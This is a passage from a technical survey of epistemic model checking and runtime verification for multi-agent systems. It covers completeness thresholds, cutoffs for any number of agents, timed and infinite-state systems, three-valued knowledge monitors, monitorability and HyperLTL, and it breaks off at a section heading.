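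This error cannot occur for statements about the present or past if the agents know the time. Huang and van der Meyden (2011) study this case, called clock semantics, in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*. All the alternatives to a situation at time 2 are then also at time 2, so a model unrolled to depth 2 contains them all. In the train example, using clock semantics changes what train 1 knows.

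| Time | Where train 2 can be if train 1 is waiting | Train 1 with a clock knows that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | train 2 is not in the tunnel |
| 2 | waiting | train 2 is not in the tunnel |
| 3 | in the tunnel | train 2 is in the tunnel |

The state (waiting, tunnel) still appears at time 3, but it is no longer an alternative to anything at time 1 or 2. The same reasoning applies to agents with synchronous perfect recall, whose alternatives also have the same length, and to knowledge about other agents' knowledge.

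The checker must include all paths of that length, not just the one or two that a witness needs. As with belief sets, it must also leave out paths that no permitted run continues. Statements about the future remain a problem even with a clock. In a model cut off at depth 2, train 1 could seem to know at time 1 that the two trains will never be waiting and in the tunnel at the same time, because that first happens at time 3. Asynchronous perfect recall is also different, because an agent without a clock may confuse situations at different depths.

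### How deep is deep enough

*On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, by Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, defines a completeness threshold for a model and a specification as a depth k such that, if there is no counterexample of length k or less, the model satisfies the specification. Searching deeper than k therefore cannot change the verdict.

Finding the smallest threshold is as hard as determining whether the model satisfies the specification, because the threshold is 0 if it does and the length of the shortest counterexample if it doesn't. Researchers therefore look for upper bounds based on the model's structure, such as its diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states.

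For a requirement such as AG(p → K_a q) under observational semantics, where p and q are basic facts, a simple bound is the number of steps needed to reach the state farthest from the start. A counterexample consists of two reachable states, and a path of that length can reach either one. The bound is 3 for the trains. Nesting more individual knowledge operators does not increase it, because each new alternative gets its own path from the start. But finding this number generally requires exploring all the reachable states, which bounded model checking is meant to avoid.

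Other operators can need a deeper search:

- **Eventually.** Suppose 999 states form a ring, and each also has a transition to and from a central state. The system can get from any state to any other in at most two steps. But the only run that avoids the central state goes all the way round the ring. To refute "the system eventually visits the central state", the checker needs a path of 998 steps before it can close the loop.
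- **Common knowledge.** All six situations of the bit protocol appear within two steps. Once the sender has an acknowledgement for a 0, the chain that shows that the 0 is not common knowledge has three links, from situation 5 to 3, 1 and 2. An encoding that allows only k links finds nothing at depth 2 and finds the chain at depth 3.
- **Perfect recall.** The two paths in a counterexample to AG(p → K_a q) have to match at every step, as in a twin plant. A model with n states has n² pairs of states, so n² − 1 steps are enough. With 1,000 states, that is 999,999 steps.

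Kacprzak and colleagues prove a general bound, which they call unsurprising, under observational semantics for their whole existential fragment, including common knowledge. A search whose depth equals the number of states in the model always gives the right answer. This depth is 18 for the trains, where the count includes ten combinations of positions and lights that never occur, and about a billion for a model with 30 on/off variables. The bound does not make the method practical for proving that a requirement is true, but the method is useful because many counterexamples are much shorter than the bound.

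### What a search without a counterexample supports

If an engineer does not know the threshold, the meaning of "no counterexample up to k" depends on what the agents remember. Under observational semantics, the search rules out only violations in which the situation and the alternative both occur within k steps, so agents may still lack the required knowledge during the first k steps. For example, a search to depth 2 finds no violation of the waiting-train requirement, even though train 1 violates it at step 1.

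The result is stronger with a clock or synchronous perfect recall. If the requirement is AG(p → K_a q) and q concerns the present or past, the search shows that the requirement holds for the first k steps of every run in the model. A system that always stops or restarts within k steps needs no further search, but if the system runs indefinitely, the search gives no guarantee after step k.

A search that finds no counterexample gives less support for requirements with "eventually". It rules out only counterexamples that enter a loop within k steps, and the shortest one could be longer. I would treat such a result as a sign that there are no simple counterexamples, but I would not use it to certify that an operator will eventually learn of every fault.

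### Removing the depth limit

In *Verification of multiagent systems via unbounded model checking*, Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek use SAT techniques to check the full logic, including secrecy requirements. For K_a φ, their algorithm searches for a pair of states in which agent a has the same local state, where the second state is reachable and φ is false in it. Each time it finds a pair, it adds a condition that excludes the first state and possibly others like it. When there are no more pairs, the conditions describe exactly the states where K_a φ is true. For AG and common knowledge, it repeats such steps until the set of states stops changing, as the BDD algorithms do.

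This method verifies both train requirements: a train in the tunnel always knows that the other is not there, and a train outside never knows whether the other is inside. The running time depends on how many rounds the algorithm needs, so a shallow bounded search may find a violation sooner. For existential formulas, Kacprzak and colleagues recommend running the two methods in parallel.

### Satisfiability solvers and decision diagrams compared

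A bounded search can also use BDDs. Męski, Penczek and Szreter (2012), in *Bounded Model Checking for Linear Time Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, developed such a method for ELTLK, the existential fragment of linear-time logic with knowledge. Their algorithm starts with the initial state and checks whether the part of the model found so far contains a witness. If not, it adds all the states one step further away and checks again. When there are no new states to add, it reports that no witness exists. It can therefore stop without an estimate of the threshold, but it has to store every state it has found.

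They tested it on a faulty pipeline, a faulty train controller and the dining cryptographers, and compared it with SAT-based bounded model checking in MCK. They also compared two ways of modelling the systems. In the standard version, all the agents can act at each step. In the interleaved version, only one action happens at a time, and only the agents that share it take part, as in the two-train example.

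| Model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | BDDs in VerICS, SAT in MCK | SAT better in most cases, usually by less than a factor of ten or so |
| Interleaved | BDDs and SAT | BDDs better overall |
| Different models | BDDs on interleaved, SAT on standard | BDDs better on most benchmarks, sometimes by several orders of magnitude |

The second result comes from a separate study that Męski and colleagues cite. The largest differences are in the last row, particularly for the train controller, but both the model and the method changed there, so these differences do not show that BDDs are thousands of times faster than SAT. In the two like-for-like comparisons, SAT did better in one and BDDs did better in the other.

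Męski and colleagues suggest that SAT did well on the standard models because it does not store the explored states. The standard models can have shorter counterexamples, since several agents can move at once, but each step also leads to more new states. For the dining cryptographers, the number of new states per step could matter more than the length of the counterexample.

Which method was faster also depended on the type of formula. On the pipeline, MCK was faster for a formula without knowledge, and BDDs on the interleaved model were faster for one with a knowledge operator. The BDD algorithm evaluates the part inside each knowledge operator separately and replaces it with a new basic fact, splitting the check into smaller ones. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and note that a witness can exist in one version of a model but not in the other.

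The restriction to existential formulas also explains why the depth-limited method in the 2025 consensus study could not check whether agents decide as early as possible. To show that they don't, a checker has to find an agent that already has the necessary common belief but is still waiting. One or two paths cannot establish that belief, because it depends on all the situations the agent considers possible.

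## Any number of agents, unbounded data and real time, from 2005

The methods described so far check one finite model with a fixed number of agents. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) lists systems whose designer does not know how many agents will take part, including auctions, voting protocols and search-and-rescue robots. Verifying such a system with three agents does not by itself show that it is correct with thirty, because extra agents can interfere in new ways. Other systems have a fixed number of agents but infinitely many states, because they store numbers of any size or depend on exact times.

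### When three agents pass and four fail

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, describe a small system that works like a guarded door. All the agents start in a waiting room. An agent can press a button, after which it stays at the button forever, or it can go through the door and come back. Each press opens the door for one passage, and the button does not work again until someone has gone through.

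Every passage therefore uses up an agent. Three agents can make at most two passages, because the last agent has nobody left to press the button. The requirement that if agent 1 goes through twice, no other agent ever goes through is therefore true for three agents. It is false for four, because agents 3 and 4 can press the button for agent 1's two passages, and agent 1 can then press it for agent 2.

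In parameterised verification, an engineer tries to prove a requirement for every number of agents at once. The usual method is to find a cutoff, a size c such that the requirement is true for c agents exactly when it is true for every larger number. The engineer then checks only the systems up to size c. But the door system has no single cutoff for all formulas about two agents. For any c, the requirement "if agent 1 goes through c − 1 times, no other agent ever goes through" is true for c agents and false for c + 1.

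Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can solve the general problem. A row of n agents can store the n cells of a Turing machine's tape. The requirement "the machine never stops" is then true for every n exactly when the machine never stops on an unlimited tape, so an algorithm for all sizes would solve the halting problem. Researchers have therefore looked for restricted kinds of system that have cutoffs.

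### Systems that have a cutoff

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the cutoff is simply the number of agents named in the formula if the system and formula meet these conditions:

- All the agents are copies of one template and have observational semantics.
- Each action involves either one agent alone or all the agents together, and the agents can always do nothing.
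- The formula concerns all continuations, applies negation only to basic facts and does not use the operator X.

Suppose the formula names agents 1 and 2. Deleting all the other agents from a run of a large system leaves a possible run of the two-agent system, because agents 1 and 2 never depend on any particular other agent. Conversely, adding agents that copy everything agent 1 does extends any run of the two-agent system to a run of a larger one. The copying takes extra steps, but these don't affect whether a formula without X holds. Since the agents are identical, a result for agents 1 and 2 applies to every pair.

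The example has any number of robots on parallel tracks. The robots start at position 0 and advance together, one position per round. Each robot has a sensor that can be wrong by one position in either direction, and the robot halts when its sensor shows 3 or more. The goal region is positions 2 to 4.

| Requirement | Robots to check | Result for any number |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the goal region never leaves it | 1 | true |
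| A robot at position 0 or 1 has not halted | 1 | true |
| A robot that has halted knows that each other robot is in the goal region | 2 | true |
| A robot that has halted knows that each other robot has halted | 2 | false |

The third requirement is true because no robot can halt before all of them have reached position 2, and none can pass position 4 without halting. The fourth fails when two robots reach position 2 and only one of them has a sensor reading of 3. An extended version of MCMAS verified the third requirement with two robots in under 0.1 seconds. With 90 robots, ordinary model checking could not finish building the model in an hour, and a result for 90 robots would not have applied to 91 robots.

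These robots hardly affect one another. The study with the door example also covers agents that interact one at a time with a shared controller, such as trains with a traffic light. Here a cutoff exists if the controller can match every shared action a single agent might be ready to take next. This condition forces the controller to finish with one agent and return to its starting state before dealing with another. The light does this each time a train passes through the tunnel. An engineer can therefore verify for any number of trains that a train in the tunnel knows no other train is there. The door fails the condition because an agent may be ready to go through before anyone has pressed the button.

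The cutoff is larger if agents also react to one another's states, because the small system needs an extra agent for each state that can trigger a reaction. In an example with robots collecting food, Kouvaros calculates a cutoff of two robots and three food sources for a formula that names one of each, so a model checker has to examine six small systems.

All these theorems exclude formulas that deny knowledge, so they can be used to show that every robot learns something, but not that an outsider never learns a secret. They also would not have replaced the hand proofs in the 2025 consensus study, because its decision rule needs common belief. Later work relaxes other assumptions. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) allow some agents to be faulty and calculate what proportion of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate. In *Formal Verification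 of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues let agents join and leave while the system runs.

### Numbers of any size

If a variable can hold any whole number, an algorithm cannot label the states one by one. Model checking is then undecidable in general, even without knowledge. In practice, though, many infinite-state models are manageable, because tools can describe an infinite set of states with a formula such as x > 3 and use a solver for the arithmetic. In 2016, Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta, in *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, used such a tool to check knowledge under observational semantics:

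1. Replace each formula K_a φ with a new on/off variable that can take any value at any step.
2. Check the resulting temporal formula with an ordinary model checker. If it is true, the original specification is true as well.
3. If there is a counterexample, determine for each of its states whether a really knows φ there. To do this, check whether φ is true in every reachable state where a has the same observation.
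4. If the new variables had the right values, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, add the correct value for that observation as a condition and go back to step 2.

The algorithm computes what an agent knows only where a possible counterexample depends on that knowledge. It does not accept formulas about what one agent knows about another agent's knowledge.

In one example, each voter chooses a whole number and a jury sees only the total. The jury must never know the first voter's choice. This requirement fails only when the total is 0, because the jury then knows that everyone chose 0. To show that there are no other violations, the tool must cover infinitely many possible totals, which it does by generalising from one observation to a whole range of them.

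The algorithm always finishes on finite models. It may run forever on an infinite model if the agent can make infinitely many different observations. If the agent can make only finitely many, the algorithm finishes for requirements that concern one state at a time, provided that the underlying model checker answers every query.

Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on a model of an aerospace power supply with batteries and redundant sensors. When the observer could remember 40 observations, the model had 20 real-valued variables and more than 500 Boolean ones, and the check took 16 minutes. A version that computed all the knowledge in advance timed out when the observer could remember only five. The method was also faster on finite models. It checked 400 dining cryptographers in 13 minutes, while MCMAS could handle no more than 240 within an hour.

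### Translating knowledge into first-order logic

*Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for what an agent knows about a program when the agent can see only some of the variables. The formula [x := y]φ means that φ is true after the program copies the value of y into x. The paper translates each formula into first-order logic, which has "for all" and "for some" but no knowledge operators, so that a solver can evaluate it.

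The translation keeps track of a condition C that describes every state the program could be in. K_a φ becomes "for all values of the variables that a cannot see, if C is true, then φ is true". An assignment changes C to describe the states that can result.

Suppose that x and y are each true or false, that a sees only x, and that every combination is possible at the start. Two similar formulas then have different meanings:

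- [x := y] K_a x means that a will know that x is true after the program runs. After the assignment, C is x = y, so the knowledge claim becomes "for all y, if x = y, then x is true". This is the case exactly when x is now true, which means that y was true at the start.
- K_a [x := y] x means that a already knows that x will be true. This becomes "for all y, y is true", which is false.

An earlier method, by Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu (2017), could handle only the first kind of formula. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that their translation is correct for both kinds, but the programs cannot contain loops and the formulas cannot nest different agents' knowledge.

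The logic allows variables that range over all whole or real numbers. The prototype does not, because its solver library could not handle formulas that mixed "for all" and "for some". The researchers replaced both with lists of cases, which works only for finite data. They tested the prototype on the dining cryptographers protocol, where every variable is true or false.

| What the formula says about one cryptographer | New method, 5 diners | New method, 10 diners | MCMAS, 5 diners | MCMAS, 10 diners |
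|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not learn which colleague paid | 0.07 s | 70 s | 0.17 s | 0.18 s |
| Knows after the protocol that its result is correct | 0.03 s | 7 s | 0.10 s | 0.12 s |
| Knows in advance that the result will be correct | 0.15 s | 17 s | 0.20 s | 0.25 s |

The new method was slightly faster for five cryptographers but far slower for ten, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest giving the translated formulas to a theorem prover that does not need to list cases. Until someone does this, the timings provide no evidence about programs with unlimited data.

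### Clocks at a railroad crossing

A model of real time also has infinitely many states, because the time between two events can be any positive real number. In *Bounded Model Checking for Knowledge and Real Time*, Lomuscio, Penczek and Woźna (2007) describe a method they first presented in 2005 for checking knowledge in such models. They represent each agent as a timed automaton, which has a finite number of locations and some clocks that all run at the same rate. An action can reset a clock to zero or require its value to be in a certain range.

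Their example is a railroad crossing with a train, a gate and a controller. The train enters the crossing at least 300 time units after it approaches, and leaves before 500. The controller signals the gate exactly 100 units after the approach, and the gate closes within another 100. The gate is therefore closed at least 100 units before the train enters the crossing.

To make the model finite, the checker groups clock values whose differences don't affect what can happen next. The largest number in this model is 500, so a single clock needs 1,002 groups: one for each whole number from 0 to 500, one for each of the 500 gaps between them, and one for everything above 500. With several clocks, the groups also record the order of the fractional parts, which determines which clock will reach a whole number next. States with the same locations and the same group allow the same sequences of actions,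 so the checker needs only one representative of each group.

The definition of knowledge also uses these groups. An agent cannot distinguish two states if its own location is the same in both and the clocks are in the same group. At time 150 after its approach, the train does not know whether the gate is closed, but at time 250 it does, because the gate can no longer be open. Since there are finitely many groups, model checking is decidable for the existential formulas that the method accepts.

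This definition lets every agent see every clock, including those inside other agents. In a real crossing, a train might have no access to the controller's clock and so know less than it does in the model. The agents also remember nothing beyond their current location and the current clock values.

### Why exact times and perfect recall are too much

In the last chapter of the lecture notes, Bollig considers an observer with perfect recall who sees the exact time of every event. Model checking these systems is decidable for a logic with past and future operators and time limits, but becomes undecidable when the logic includes knowledge, even for the opacity formula G ¬K_a P s alone.

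The proof adapts the earlier construction for opacity, which had private runs that contain the secret and public runs that do not. N is now a timed automaton, which reads letters with exact times attached. A private run can produce any timed sequence of letters after the secret, while a public run can produce only the sequences that N accepts. The secret is therefore safe exactly when N accepts every timed sequence, and Alur and Dill proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton does.

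Belief sets no longer solve the problem, because each possibility in the set has its own clock values. If a hidden event could have reset a clock at any of a thousand moments, the observer may have to consider a thousand values for that clock. A longer run can require more, so no fixed number of clocks is enough.

Fault detection remains decidable when the deadline is a length of time instead of a number of steps, because two runs are enough to show a violation. The algorithm can use a twin plant with a clock in place of the step counter. The two copies together have a fixed number of clocks, so the checker can group clock values as in the railroad example.

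To prove secrecy, an engineer has to give up either exact times or perfect recall. If time advances in whole steps, belief sets are finite again and the earlier algorithms apply, including the exponential-memory algorithm for formulas with deadlines. But the proof covers only adversaries who cannot measure time more finely than the model does. Observational semantics with grouped clock values also makes the model finite, but the proof does not cover an adversary who keeps a record of past observations.

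Real time also affects how an engineer builds a detector. Bollig gives an example in which either a fault produces an event before time 1, or there is no fault and the first event comes after time 100. If nothing has happened by time 1, an observer with a clock knows that there has been no fault. A program that runs only when an event arrives cannot report this until after time 100, so it also needs a timer.

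## Monitors that report what an observer knows, from 2006

The fault detectors described so far watch for a single hidden event. Runtime verification extends the idea to any requirement in temporal logic. A temporal formula describes an infinite run, but at any point a monitor has received only a finite beginning of one, called a prefix, so researchers had to decide what it should report. In 2006, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three verdicts, true, false and undecided, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*. They worked out the details in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). LTL is linear temporal logic, which has operators such as G, F and X but none for knowledge. Also in 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined which requirements are worth monitoring. The 2026 lecture notes by Bollig connect both ideas to the logic of knowledge.

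### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a common problem in C++ programs. Before the main part of a program starts, the computer sets up certain objects in an order that the language leaves undefined. If a thread starts during this stage, the locks that it needs may not exist yet. The requirement is

¬spawn U init,

where φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. The monitor's verdict depends on how the run could continue:

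- The verdict is true if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- It is false if no continuation does.
- It is undecided in all other cases.

The monitor therefore starts with "undecided". If initialisation finishes first, it reports "true", and threads may start freely from then on. If a thread starts first, it reports "false". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give one before either event, and an early "true" would hide the possibility of a later violation.

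### The verdict as a statement of knowledge

In this example, the monitor receives every relevant event but has no model of the program, so it must allow for any continuation. Bollig considers a more general case, in which an observer *a* sees only some of the facts but has a model of the possible runs. The monitor must then allow for every run of the model that fits *a*'s observations so far.

The requirement φ concerns the run from its first step, but the monitor gives its verdict later. Bollig therefore writes φ̂ for P(first ∧ φ), where "first" is true only at the first step. At any later time, φ̂ means "this run, taken from its beginning, satisfies φ". The three verdicts become:

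- true if K_a φ̂, so a knows that the run satisfies φ;
- false if K_a ¬φ̂, so a knows that it does not;
- undecided if a knows neither.

The definition by Bauer and colleagues is the special case in which the observer a sees everything and the model allows every sequence of events. The runs that a considers possible are then exactly the continuations of the prefix.

A more informative model can lead to more verdicts. In one of Bollig's examples, a system shows p for a while, then either r or an error e, and then p forever. The requirement is that e never occurs. When r appears, the monitor reports "true", because the model has no run with both r and e. Without the model, the monitor could never confirm this requirement, since an error could always come later.

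### Building a monitor from two automata

Bollig's construction runs two of the knowledge monitors from the section on perfect recall on the same observations. Each tracks a belief set and tests whether a formula is true in every member. The first tests φ̂ and the second tests ¬φ̂. The combined monitor reports "true" if the first test succeeds, "false" if the second does, and "undecided" if neither does.

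Another of Bollig's examples shows how this works. A system idles for some finite time. It then either has an error and goes into recovery mode forever, or goes into safe mode forever without an error. The observer cannot see the error, but each mode has its own signal. The property to monitor is F e, "an error occurs at some time". Labelling the model with the truth of φ̂ splits the idle state in two:

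1. idle, with an error to come (φ̂ is true);
2. idle, with no error to come (φ̂ is false);
3. recovery mode (φ̂ is true);
4. safe mode (φ̂ is false).

| Step | Observation | Belief set | K_a φ̂ | K_a ¬φ̂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | {1, 2} | no | no | undecided |
| 2 | nothing | {1, 2} | no | no | undecided |
| 3 | recovery signal | {3} | yes | no | true |
| 4 | recovery signal | {3} | yes | no | true |

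If the safe signal had appeared at step 3, the belief set would have been {4} and the verdict "false". In this construction, negating a formula only reverses the labels, so both automata always have the same belief set. A program can store one set and apply two tests to it.

Bauer and colleagues build their monitor from the formula alone. They translate φ and ¬φ into two automata that read infinite runs, and mark the states from which each automaton can still accept some continuation. The monitor tracks which marked states each automaton could be in. If none remain for ¬φ, every continuation satisfies φ and the verdict is "true". If none remain for φ, the verdict is "false".

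In the worst case, the number of states in the finished monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. To measure monitor size in practice, Bauer and colleagues used 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of real specifications. For 54 formulas, the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula. The monitors for the other 43 had a single state and could only report "undecided".

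### Why a verdict never changes

Once the monitor reports "true" or "false", later observations cannot change the verdict. If it reports "true", every run that fits the observations so far satisfies φ. Any run that fits a longer record also fits the shorter one, so it satisfies φ too. Since φ concerns the whole run from its first step, its truth does not depend on when the monitor evaluates it. The same argument works for "false".

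The proof relies on perfect recall, because an observer that forgot the decisive evidence would go back to "undecided". It also assumes a fixed model, so if the model is wrong, a wrong verdict may be permanent.

### Safety, co-safety and prefixes that settle nothing

A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which the verdict is "false", as with "the valve never opens". A requirement is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix after which the verdict is "true", as with "the valve opens at some time".

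Bauer and colleagues call a prefix good if it settles the verdict as "true", bad if it settles the verdict as "false", and ugly if no finite continuation can settle the verdict. A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

The following examples, from Bollig and from Bauer and colleagues, assume that the observer sees everything and any sequence of events is possible.

| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | What settles the verdict |
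|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gp | yes | no | yes | a step without p: false |
| Fp | no | yes | yes | a step with p: true |
| Xp | yes | yes | yes | the second step |
| Fp ∨ Gr | no | no | yes | a step with p: true |
| GFp | no | no | no | nothing |
| Xp ∨ GFp | no | no | no | p at the second step: true; otherwise nothing |

GFp means that p is true infinitely often. After any prefix, p might be true at every step from then on or never again, so every prefix is ugly. Xp ∨ GFp is not monitorable either, but its monitor is still useful in runs where p is true at the second step.

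All safety properties are monitorable. If the verdict is still undecided after a prefix, some continuation violates the property, because otherwise the verdict would be "true". A violation of a safety property can be detected after finitely many steps, so a verdict is still possible. The proof for co-safety properties is the same with "true" and "false" exchanged.

For a safety property, a long period without an alarm gives some basis for thinking that the requirement is met, because a run that never triggers "false" does satisfy it. This reasoning does not work for every monitorable requirement. With Fp ∨ Gr, if p never occurs, the monitor reports "undecided" forever both when r is always true, which satisfies the formula, and when r is never true, which violates it.

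A bounded model checker could refute Fp by finding a loop without p, but a monitor cannot refute it just because the same observation occurs twice. The system's full state may have changed between the two observations, and even if it has not, the system may take a different path next time.

### A verdict that could come but may not

Monitorability guarantees that some continuation of the run would let the monitor reach a verdict, but not that this continuation will occur. In the bit protocol, "the receiver eventually gets the bit" is monitorable, but the monitor reports "undecided" forever if the channel loses every message.

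Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) prove in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* that any monitor with n states has a fixed sequence of at most (n − 1)² events that settles the verdict, whatever happened before it. But the system may never produce that sequence.

They also show that a requirement can be monitorable for a trivial reason. Suppose a system produces only the signals a and b, and the requirement is that a appears infinitely often. No prefix can settle this. If we add a third signal c to the list of possible signals and the requirement also forbids c, it becomes monitorable, because a c at any point would violate it. But if the system never sends c, the monitor is useless. An engineer should therefore check monitorability against a model that leaves out signals the system cannot produce.

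A monitor can meet the formal definition given by Diekert and colleagues and still miss violations. The definition requires that verdicts be correct and that a verdict always remain possible, but not that the monitor report every violation it could detect. Suppose a run must start with exactly 1,000 a's followed by b and a, and must never contain two b's in a row. A three-state monitor can check only for two b's in a row. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses a run that starts with b and then contains only a's. The monitors built by Bollig and by Bauer and colleagues avoid this because they report each verdict as soon as the observations determine it.

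### Deciding whether a requirement is monitorable

For a given model, Bollig decides monitorability by searching a finite graph:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of observations that the model can produce.
2. Run it side by side with the two knowledge automata, and find all the combined states that they can reach.
3. Check that from each of these states, the search can reach one with the verdict "true" or "false".

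In the example with recovery and safe modes, either signal can follow any period of idling, so F e is monitorable. In system S2 from the section on faults, every run looks the same to the observer, so the search never reaches a verdict and F e is not monitorable.

How hard the problem is depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. If the requirement is written as a Büchi automaton, which is a finite automaton that reads infinite runs, and any sequence of events is possible, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm that Diekert and colleagues describe goes through the sets of states that the automaton could be in after some prefix. For each set, it looks for a later one from which either every continuation satisfies the requirement or none does. There can be exponentially many sets, but the algorithm needs to store only a few at a time.

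An LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than the corresponding automaton, so the same method may need exponential memory for formulas. Whether this much memory is necessary is still an open question. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) announced a proof that polynomial memory is enough for formulas too, but both Diekert and colleagues and Bollig give only an exponential upper bound. There is reason for caution about the announced result, because researchers had also believed that polynomial memory was enough for a related problem. That problem is deciding whether every prefix has some continuation that satisfies the formula, and Diekert and colleagues prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete.

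Bollig's method also accepts requirements with knowledge operators, but they add the same costs as in model checking under perfect recall.

### What a prefix can settle about knowledge

To monitor a requirement such as "a never learns the secret", an observer must be able to tell what a knows. Suppose an observer m has the same model as a and sees everything a sees, as well as the hidden event e. For example, m could be a test engineer who deliberately causes faults and has a copy of the operator's display. At each step, m can work out a's belief set and therefore whether K_a P e is true.

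In a simple example model, an event e can occur at any step. Only after e has occurred can a signal r appear, at any later step or never. Agent a sees only r. From the first r onward, a knows that e has occurred. Before that, a does not know, because a run without e would look the same to it.

The next table shows when m's monitor gives a verdict in this model and in two of the earlier systems. In S2, e leaves no trace. In S4, a fairness assumption guarantees that r eventually follows e, but sets no time limit.

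| Requirement | r may follow e | S2: r never follows e | S4: r always follows e |
|---|---|---|---|
| a never learns of e: G ¬K_a P e | false at the first r; never true | true at once | false when e occurs; never true |
| a eventually learns of e: F K_a P e | true at the first r; never false | false at once | true when e occurs; never false |
| Every e is eventually known: G(e → F K_a P e) | true at the first r; never false | false when e occurs; never true | true at once |
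| Every e is known D steps later: G(e → X^D K_a P e) | true if r appears within D steps of the first e; false if not | false when e occurs; never true | as in the first model |

In the first model, secrecy is a safety property. Once *r* appears, agent *a* knows the secret, but no prefix can confirm that *a* will never learn it, because *r* could still appear later. Eventual learning is a co-safety property, so a prefix can confirm it but not refute it.

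The requirement "every fault is eventually known" can stay undecided forever both in a run with no faults, which satisfies it, and in a run where a fault occurs at the first step and r never appears, which violates it. With a deadline of D steps, the monitor gives the second run the verdict "false" D steps after the fault, and only runs without any fault stay undecided.

The third requirement becomes true at the first r because a never forgets that some fault has occurred. If the system can be repaired and break again, an engineer may instead want a to recognise each new period of failure. This could be written G(f → F K_a f), where f means "the system is faulty now". If a may or may not notice each new fault, this requirement, like GFp, is not monitorable. No prefix can settle it, because a may still notice the current fault and may miss a later one.

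Agent a cannot replace m in reporting a missed deadline as soon as it passes. To do so from its own evidence, a would have to know both that a fault has occurred and that a does not know of one, which is impossible because knowing the first would make the second false. A monitor for missed deadlines therefore needs evidence of faults that the operator lacks. An observer with less information than a may be unable to judge a's knowledge. In system S1, for example, a supervisor who sees only that time passes can never tell whether the operator will learn of a fault.

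### How the model changes the answer

If every run of the model satisfies a requirement, the monitor reports "true" before it has observed anything. This is why it reports "true" for secrecy at once in S2, where model checking would have given the same answer. It likewise reports "false" from the start if every run violates the requirement. Observing the system can add information only when some runs of the model satisfy the requirement and others violate it.

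A model can also help a monitor settle a requirement partway through a run. In the system with recovery and safe modes, no error can occur after the safe signal. Once that signal appears, the monitor can confirm that a will never learn of an error and refute the claim that a eventually will. It could reach neither conclusion without the model. The monitor can even reach a verdict on GFp if the model includes a shutdown signal after which p never occurs.

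Some of these verdicts depend on assumptions that observations cannot test. In S4, as soon as the fault occurs, the monitor reports that a will learn of it, although r has not yet appeared. This verdict is based only on the assumption that r eventually follows. If r never appears in the real system, the verdict is wrong, but no finite prefix can show this, since the model allows any finite delay. The requirement with a deadline avoids this problem because its verdict in S4 depends on whether r appears in time.

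Other mistakes in a model do show up in the observations. If the system produces a sequence that no run of the model can produce, the belief set becomes empty. Bollig's construction guarantees correct verdicts only for sequences that the model allows. When the set is empty, both of the construction's tests succeed because there is no member for which either could fail, and the rule for combining them gives "true". A practical monitor should therefore check first whether the belief set is empty and, if it is, report that the model does not match the system.

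## Monitoring knowledge without a full model, from 2014

The monitors in the previous section use a model of the system to work out which other runs would look the same to an agent. Many systems have no such model, and their operators have only logs of past runs. Logs record only what happened, but an agent's knowledge also depends on what could have happened instead. In 2014, researchers introduced a logic for requirements that compare several runs. This logic helps show which claims about knowledge a collection of logs can prove or disprove.

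### Requirements on sets of runs

Some security requirements make sense only for several runs at once. Suppose a program must keep a number h secret, but it sets a public variable l to 1 if h is 0 and to 0 otherwise. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs. Such a requirement is a hyperproperty, a term Clarkson and Schneider introduced in 2008 for a property of a set of runs.

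*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) defined the logic HyperLTL for such requirements. A formula begins with quantifiers over runs, where ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for some run π". The rest is an ordinary temporal formula, except that each basic fact is labelled with the name of a run. For example, e_π means that e is true on run π at the current step. The temporal operators move along all the named runs together.

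Take the requirement that whenever an alarm sounds, a knows that a fault has occurred:

G(alarm → K_a P e).

As before, a has perfect recall and sees only the signals p and r. The requirement fails if the alarm sounds at some step of a run π, and another run π′ looks the same to a up to that step but has had no fault. Let "match" stand for

(p_π ↔ p_π′) ∧ (r_π ↔ r_π′) ∧ ¬e_π′,

which means that a sees the same signals on both runs at the current step and π′ has no fault there. The requirement then becomes

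∀π. ∀π′. ¬(match U (match ∧ alarm_π)).

A second quantifier over runs replaces the knowledge operator. The twin plant from the section on faults is used to search for the same kind of pair of runs.

This translation does not work for every knowledge formula. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) gives the example of an agent that sees only that time passes. For this agent, F K_a ¬p requires a single step at which p is false in every run. A HyperLTL formula quantifies over runs before steps, so it can require each run to have a step where p is false, but not that all runs share that step. Clarkson and colleagues had stated that HyperLTL covers the whole logic of knowledge and linear time. Their proof relies on an extended semantics in which runs can carry extra facts not in the model, and these facts can mark the shared step. *Logics and Algorithms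 for Hyperproperties* (2025) notes that adding quantifiers over basic facts to HyperLTL is enough to cover this logic.

### What logs can refute and what they can establish

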